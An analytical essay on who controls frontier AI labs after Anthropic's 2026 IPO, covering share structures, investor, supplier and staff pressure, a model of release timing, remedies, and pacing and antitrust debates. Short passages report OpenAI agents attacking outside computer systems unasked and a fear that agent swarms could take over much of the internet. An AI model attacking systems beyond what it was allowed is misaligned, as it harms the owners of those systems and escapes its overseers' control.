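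The founders' single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic sells. It is meant to help protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they would keep this control even if they gave away 98% of their other shares. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shares. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their joint holding company for 90 days.

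The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. It elects four of the seven directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), and the founders' share determines who gets the other three seats.

Outside investors had more formal power over Anthropic before the IPO. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the earlier board, where private investors with preferred shares elected one director. A supermajority of investors could also end the trust, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them.

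Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trust wants to delay it. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the S-1 gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. So although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, the trust would have to act through its four directors, who could outvote the other three and replace the chief executive. The founders couldn't vote these four out, so they would need the employees' help to win.

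The trust hasn't always had its majority in practice. One of its directors resigned in May 2026 and his seat was still empty in October. That left three directors on each side, and loops notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Public shareholders can't win such a dispute. Even after the founders' share has gone, the trust would choose most of the directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so investors could only slowly replace the ones the trust doesn't choose.

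The founders still have a financial reason to care about the share price. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A delay that lowered the price by 1% would cost each founder about $200 million, of which $160 million would have gone to charity. A founder who believes the charities will do a lot of good may mind losing that $160 million as much as losing money they would have kept.

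### Votes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted this power in an agreement with California's attorney general.

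On paper, this power to stop a release is clearer than any that exists at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus giving its board the final say over a dangerous model.

But the foundation has much more to lose from a delay than Anthropic's trustees do. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its 26% stake is worth $325 billion, so a delay that lowered the valuation by 1% would cost the foundation more than $3 billion. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, does not, which should make it easier for him to object.

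Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and has no trust or foundation above it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the company's votes through special shares. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

A company with plenty of cash and founders who hold a majority of votes can still be impatient, as Google's first answer to ChatGPT shows. Alphabet made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022. In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, which it opened to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that some employees who tested Bard had begged the company not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it wasn't ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

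Investors can't have used their votes to force Google to launch Bard. Google may have been defending its share price, or equally the search business that earned most of its profit. Investors also punished a mistake made in haste. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after journalists noticed a factual error about a space telescope in an advertisement for Bard.

### Conditions on new money

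An investor without votes can still refuse to buy shares, or buy them only on certain conditions. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank attached a similar condition to the $40 billion round of March 2025, which it could cut to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year.

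OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring removed a limit on investors' profits, which for its earliest backers had been 100 times their money. This is the best-documented case of investors changing how a frontier lab works, though they didn't get everything. OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

None of the publicly known conditions concerned release dates or testing. The restructuring may still have affected them indirectly, because investors without a profit limit gain more if OpenAI dominates the industry. The structure could come under more pressure before OpenAI's IPO. Fortune quotes one observer who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement in case it stood in the way of "a reasonable valuation".

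Investors who hope a lab will dominate can put this pressure on it only if it needs money. By the earlier estimates, OpenAI's cash would last between 5 and 20 months from the end of 2026, so it will soon have to listen to investors again. Anthropic has roughly $240 billion and could turn down unwelcome conditions for years.

### Suppliers who own shares

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the IPO and Google owned 13.4%, by Zinner's figures, but neither could vote on general matters. They have more influence as suppliers. Their contracts and those of other suppliers determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent.

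One of these arrangements directly rewards expansion. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages tied to milestones in the delivery and use of its chips. Its $2.5 billion purchase in November counts toward that total, so Anthropic received the first half without waiting for the milestones. Google similarly paid about $10 billion in November and now has that much less to provide later.

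A supplier that owns shares in a lab usually has more to gain from selling it equipment than from a rise in the lab's share price. Suppose a company owns $1 billion of a lab's shares, about what the chip company Broadcom bought in November, and also sells the lab $10 billion of equipment a year at a 40% profit. If the lab slows down and orders 5% less, the supplier loses $200 million of profit. If the lab's share price falls by 1%, the supplier loses only $10 million. The supplier would want the lab to keep buying equipment, but might not care whether a particular model comes out in March or May.

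Amazon has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its $50 billion investment in OpenAI bought roughly 6% of that company. If OpenAI wins a customer from Anthropic, Amazon's gain on one stake and loss on the other partly cancel out. If both labs expand, Amazon gains on both stakes and sells more computing capacity. For Google, by contrast, a delay at Anthropic would hurt its investment but help its own models.

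Zinner points out that the suppliers' contractual rights don't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic can also play its suppliers off against each other to some extent, because it has several: a funding announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state investor, lists compute deals with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX. But when compute is scarce, a lab can't quickly replace a supplier that provides several gigawatts of it.

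### Staff who own shares

Employees can push harder than most investors can because a lab can't build models without its staff. They also have a direct interest in the lab's valuation. OpenAI's staff received $2.6 billion in shares in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of a little over $10 billion.

A lower valuation makes paying employees in shares more expensive. At $1.25 trillion, $10.4 billion of shares a year is 0.83% of the company. If the valuation fell by a fifth, the same pay would take 1.04%. The company could afford the extra 0.2% a year, but that wouldn't compensate employees for the lost value of the shares they already have. An engineer with $5 million of shares would lose $1 million, and a rival's offer would look more attractive. Managers who fear losing their best people may therefore protect the valuation even if no investor asks them to.

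Owning shares gives employees a reason to want speed, but they don't always put the share price first, and some will still object to a release they consider dangerous. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees, many of whom owned Google shares, signed a petition against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. OpenAI employees were also among those who complained to the press about hurried safety tests.

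### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had full legal control of the company, fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. The deal valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation earlier that year. The firing put the sale in doubt.

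Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and brought him back. Microsoft had other leverage. Semafor reported that it had paid only a fraction of its $10 billion investment, and that much of the investment was computing capacity. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The share sale later went ahead.

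The crisis is strong evidence that legal control isn't enough when nearly everyone who does the work is ready to leave. The directors had the right to refuse, but they might have been left running a company with almost no employees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concludes that real power in an AI company may not match what is on paper. Founders and employees could also unite against Anthropic's trust, and by Mowshowitz's account they can already overrule it legally.

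The evidence that the share sale caused the revolt is weaker. The board gave staff little explanation, many of them were loyal to Altman, and Microsoft's offer made threatening to leave less risky. If employees with valuable shares had signed much more often than recent recruits with few, money would be a likely motive. But more than nine in ten employees signed, which leaves little difference between the two groups to explain.

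Stokel-Walker reports that an outside review later found the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Safety had some bearing on that breakdown, though, since one of the directors, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The crisis wasn't about a release, but it shows that the staff could probably have forced the board to launch a model it wanted to delay.

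### Could a slower lab stay at the frontier?

Investors may not need to influence labs if competition drives out those that give up profits. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that companies that don't behave roughly as if they were maximizing profits are unlikely to stay in business. In AI, the argument would be that the lab with the best model earns the most and attracts the most investment, then uses the money to build the next model.

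Two hypothetical labs start with equal budgets. Each year, one spends everything on capabilities and products, while the other spends 10% on safety work that customers can't see. If each dollar spent on capabilities and products brings in three dollars for the next year's budget, the second lab has 90% as much to spend as its rival after one year and 59% after five. By then, it may be unable to train a frontier model.

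Founders with voting control and enough cash may be able to resist investors' pressure to move faster. Anthropic spent $14.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $58 billion a year. Its $240 billion could cover 10% of that, or $5.8 billion a year, for about 41 years. If its spending tripled every year, the money would cover 10% for only about four years. Cash also can't replace the months a lab loses by testing its models for longer.

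Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes, so he can resist pressure from investors. In October 2022, Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm Altimeter later backed Anthropic, urged Meta in an open letter to cut its staff costs by at least 20% and spend much less on virtual reality. Sixteen days later, Meta announced that it would dismiss 11,000 people, though it might have done so anyway because its revenue was falling. But Zuckerberg kept spending on virtual reality, and that division lost more in 2023 than in 2022. Gerstner also wanted Meta to spend less on data centers, so investors don't always ask a company to expand faster.

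Voting control protects founders whether they choose to race or wait, so it counters investor pressure for speed only if they want to refuse it. Anthropic's founders could slow down without losing control of the company, but Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that they won't do so alone. They may think that a lab that falls behind loses its influence over how the others behave.

The argument that only profit-maximizing labs survive has another weakness. A lab counts as a frontier lab only while it keeps up, so anyone who studies frontier labs will find few slow ones, whatever investors do. Because there are so few labs, luck and technical skill can also matter more than the share each spends on safety. Anthropic turned down some revenue and still overtook OpenAI among business customers, so a lab can survive a moderate sacrifice for a while. Nobody knows whether a lab could stay near the front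 after pausing for a year.

### What happens after companies go public

An IPO gives managers a share price to watch every day. In Bernstein's study, described earlier, patent quality fell after an IPO partly because skilled inventors left and those who stayed became less productive. The listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

Something similar could happen at Anthropic, where the IPO has made many employees rich enough to leave. If experienced safety researchers leave, the company can replace them, but their replacements may take time to learn where its models tend to fail. The same would be true of capability researchers, so departures could make Anthropic slower as well as less careful.

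*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, 2015) compares listed American companies with similar private ones. It finds that the listed companies invest substantially less and respond less to new opportunities. The difference is greatest in industries where share prices react most strongly to news about profits, which suggests that managers sacrifice investment to protect current earnings.

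In a 2016 study of the American natural gas industry, Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard found the opposite. When new opportunities required a lot of capital, private companies sold projects to listed companies, which could raise money more easily, instead of drilling more themselves. Frontier AI is extremely capital-intensive, so this result may fit Anthropic better. It suggests that a listing would help the company buy more compute, though Anthropic had already raised tens of billions of dollars privately.

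Both findings can apply to the same lab. Since investors notice new data centers more easily than longer safety tests, a listed lab might spend more on compute and less on tests. None of these studies measures that, and most of the companies studied lack a founder who can ignore shareholders' votes.

Investors who accepted founder control generally haven't done badly. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with especially promising companies can probably demand more votes, so the votes may not have caused the higher returns. But given this record, investors have little reason to pay less for Anthropic just because they can't control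 it.

By 5 December 2026, Anthropic had been a listed company for 16 days. It hadn't published quarterly results or launched a new flagship model in that time, so its behavior so far can't show whether the listing has changed how long it tests its models.

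## What would a fall in valuations do, and which remedies fit which cause?

Anthropic's share price can now fall on any trading day, and OpenAI has already had to accept a lower valuation than it wanted. A fall affects three terms of the release rule. New funding becomes scarcer, which raises the value of cash (λ) and favors early release. The company's value (V) also falls, so it has less to lose in an accident, which again favors early release. But if the prize for leading shrinks, the cost of delay (g) may fall too, which favors waiting.

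Dividing the release rule by V shows how large the added accident risk (p) can be before a lab decides to wait. The lab releases early if

p < g + λRd/V

The lab in the earlier example can gain two months of revenue, at $1 billion a month, by releasing early. With a valuation of $1,250 billion, plenty of cash and a g of 1%, it releases early if p is below 1.16%. The table shows this limit after a fall in valuation. A lab with a higher limit is less careful.

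| What else changes | Limit at V = $625 billion | Limit at V = $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.32% | 1.80% |
| λ rises to 1.7 | 1.54% | 2.36% |
| g falls to 0.5% | 0.82% | 1.30% |
| g falls to 0.5% and λ rises to 1.7 | 1.04% | 1.86% |
| g falls to zero and λ rises to 1.7 | 0.54% | 1.36% |

A fall in valuation makes a lab more careful only when g falls by more than λRd/V rises. If the valuation and g both halve, the lab becomes more careful even if it is also short of cash. After an 80% fall, a lab short of cash becomes less careful even if delay no longer costs it anything. A moderate fall is therefore more likely than a collapse to make a lab careful.

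A collapse in valuations would probably hurt sales too. If the monthly revenue from an early release also halved, the limit of 1.86% would drop to 1.18%, almost where it was before the collapse.

How g changes depends on why investors lost confidence. If they decide that AI will earn less but that the leader will still take most of it, every payoff shrinks in proportion and g stays the same. If they decide that rivals can copy any model within months, being first matters less and g falls. If they lose confidence in only one lab, its g may rise, because its next model could be its last chance to win them back.

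A fall can also remove a reason to hurry. Once the price drops to what managers privately thought their lab was worth, they no longer have to defend a much higher one.

Compute commitments could instead give owners a reason to gamble, as a large debt would, if the computing capacity had also lost value. If Anthropic's valuation fell 80% from the listing price, its commitments would be three times the new valuation.

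A lab whose valuation fell would have less money for training, which would slow its progress on capabilities. Google could keep spending, as Samsung did when other memory makers ran out of cash. A fall in valuations could therefore leave fewer labs competing, and the weakest could take more risk per release until they dropped out.

### OpenAI in 2027

OpenAI's unfinished funding round may soon test some of this. The Financial Times called the company's ability to raise cash a core concern for investors, second only to its valuation, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). Anthropic's IPO made matters worse for OpenAI by taking money that might have gone to it and by pricing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion first expected, as Faisal reports. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the IPO's biggest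 loser, according to Landymore.

Sam Altman gave a different reason for OpenAI's delayed listing, saying the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Staying private protects OpenAI from a daily share price but also closes off its largest possible source of cash, so the decision could both lower g and raise λ.

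The next year could produce several kinds of evidence.

| What OpenAI does | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Shortens its tests as its money runs low | Little, since both explanations predict it |
| Raises several years of cash, then tests for longer | Support for the cash explanation |
| Raises several years of cash, but keeps its tests short | Support for the valuation explanation |
| Shortens its tests while Anthropic and Google keep theirs | Support for the cash explanation, if all three face the same competition |
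| Tests for longer as its money runs low | Evidence against both |

Outsiders would need to know how long OpenAI tested each model and whether it changed the model afterwards to use this evidence. A new law or a serious accident could also change all the labs' behavior at the same time, whatever their finances.

### Matching remedies to causes

A remedy for a cash shortage may do nothing about a race for dominance. The table shows which part of the rule each remedy changes.

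| Remedy | Effect on the release rule | Cause it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Adds damages to the cost of an accident | Either, while the lab can pay |
| Compulsory insurance | Takes a premium out of the early revenue | Cash |
| Cash reserve | Keeps λ close to 1 | Cash |
| Funding conditional on safety tests | Makes a lab that skips tests lose new money | Cash |
| Disclosure of safety spending | May lower g | Valuation |
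| Required outside testing | Removes the choice to skip tests, and lowers g if rivals must also wait | Either |
| Agreed limit on pace | Lowers g | Valuation |

Liability makes a lab pay for harm to other people, but it is weakest just after a collapse in valuations, because a lab can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose an accident would do $300 billion of damage to outsiders but little to the lab itself, and that skipping tests adds a 1% risk of it. Leaving g aside, a lab that can't be sued gains $2 billion by hurrying. If it has to pay the damages, its expected loss is $3 billion, so it waits. If its valuation fell to $150 billion, its expected loss would be only $1.5 billion, so it would hurry.

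Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside any new regulation. He argues that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability is enough on its own. Under a standard of reasonable care, victims also have to show that the lab was careless, which is difficult if only the lab knows what it tested.

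Insurance makes a lab pay now for harm it might cause later. Suppose the law requires a lab to buy $200 billion of cover for harm to others, and the insurer charges an extra 1% of that if the lab skips its tests. The extra $2 billion cancels the revenue from releasing early. This works even on a desperate lab, because λ multiplies the premium as well as the revenue. It works less well on a lab that hurries for the sake of its valuation. If g is 2% and p is 1%, hurrying still saves that lab an expected $12.5 billion, so it pays the premium and releases early.

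The bigger problem is that a catastrophe may be too large to insure. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover one. Cover of $200 billion would pay for only 4% of an accident that did $5 trillion of damage, and even that much may not be available. The reinsurer Swiss Re put the industry's losses from all natural catastrophes in 2024 at $137 billion. Insurers also have few past AI accidents from which to estimate p. If they can't tell careful labs from careless ones, they must charge both the same, and a careless lab can then pass the cost of its accidents to its insurer.

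A cash reserve lowers λ by keeping a lab out of an emergency. A year's reserve for OpenAI would be about $40 billion, its expected cash burn for 2027. Lowering λ from 1.7 to 1 hardly changes the limit on p at a valuation of $1,250 billion, but reduces it by 0.56 percentage points at $250 billion, so the reserve matters most after valuations fall. But the lab has to build the reserve beforehand, which means raising more money and giving investors more influence. The reserve also lowers λ only if a regulator lets the lab spend it in a crisis.

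Investors could instead pay part of a funding round only after a model passes agreed safety tests. A lab that sells $10 billion of shares for the same amount in cash gains $10 billion × (λ − 1) from the deal. If λ is 1.7, losing the deal costs the lab $7 billion, more than the $3.4 billion that two months of early revenue are worth to it. If λ is 1, losing the deal costs it nothing. The loss exceeds the value of the early revenue only when λ is above 1.25, so the condition would have little effect on Anthropic. Investors who want speed may also agree to easy tests or require none.

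Disclosure is meant to stop managers from cutting whatever investors can't see. If investors could tell a careful lab from a slow one, they might punish a delay less. Labs would first need a common definition of safety spending and someone to check the figures, since a lab can now honestly report 4% or 12% for the same work. Disclosure can also backfire, because investors who care only about growth may treat a high figure as waste, which would raise g.

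### Outside testing and the White House accord

A legal requirement for outside tests helps with both causes, because no lab can then skip the tests to earn money or overtake a rival. In Gan's model of the race, a lab that waits loses less than a tenth as much when its rivals wait too as when it waits alone.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, objects that models would have to wait for approval while China ignored the same rules. Fortune (2026) responds with computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This comparison is a good answer to the fear that safety rules destroy competition, but not to the fear of delays, which would depend on the number of qualified testers.

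American labs have so far accepted outside testing only as a promise. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use
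- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu reports.

The accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this gap critical. A lab could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or leave the largest risks out of the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would gain from stricter standards, but her objection is sound. A narrow audit could even make things worse if customers mistook it for approval of the whole model. The accord also doesn't make anyone wait, so g stays roughly the same.

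### Amodei's plan to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted to give safety work time to keep up, but did not propose that labs stop training models.

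His plan had three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could do this alone and committed to it. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires labs in democratic countries to work together, with government support. The third requires democratic governments to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

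*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei added two voluntary measures at the end of November. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei also outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

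If a month's delay cost 2.75% of a lab's value, as Gan assumes, six weeks would cost Anthropic about $60 billion at its listing price. Researchers could now use the movement of Anthropic's shares when it announces a delay to help estimate the true figure. This announcement is a poor one to use, because the same essay called for laws that would affect every lab.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic can withdraw its invitation to embedded evaluators, whereas bank supervisors, Amodei's example, have the government's backing. Karpf also expects evaluators who earn a fraction of an Anthropic salary to apply for jobs there, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop its client Enron. Public reports would reduce the danger of leniency, because other experts could challenge a lenient report.

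### What the other labs did

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's first essay. Altman and Elon Musk were among those who responded favorably, which required no sacrifice from them that day. Later that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

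Launches didn't slow down that autumn. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least four new top models between 12 September and 5 December, which is about their average rate over the previous year. This is only weak evidence that the endorsements were empty, because the labs had probably trained most of those models before September, and OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1. A real slowdown would show up first in training, which only the labs and their evaluators can see.

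### The obstacle in competition law

American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers such agreements, and courts usually condemn them without hearing the companies' reasons. A joint pause could look like exactly that, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange it:

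- If each lab decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells them when to pause, the arrangement is easier to defend but still risky.
- If the labs sign a formal agreement with each other, the risk is highest.

For a pause to work, labs need firm commitments, notice of each other's test results, and penalties for cheating, but these same features would prove an illegal agreement. Courts may not accept safety as a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

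Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They base the case on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

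A law requiring every lab to stop at a certain level of danger would largely solve the problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could become cover for ordinary collusion.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race and didn't delay its IPO. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly warns that heavy regulation could entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

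Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This gives the critics some support, because a market leader would want a slowdown on those terms. But the same terms make the slowdown workable, since a lab that keeps its place has little reason to cheat.

The design of a limit matters more than the proposer's motive. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader. If a rule makes every lab progress at half speed, the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader's advantage lasts twice as long. If the rule instead holds every lab at the leader's present level until safeguards improve, the follower catches up in four months and the leader loses its advantage. Investors who have paid for dominance would much prefer the half-speed rule, and the limits on the "rate" of progress in Amodei's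 September plan are closer to that rule.
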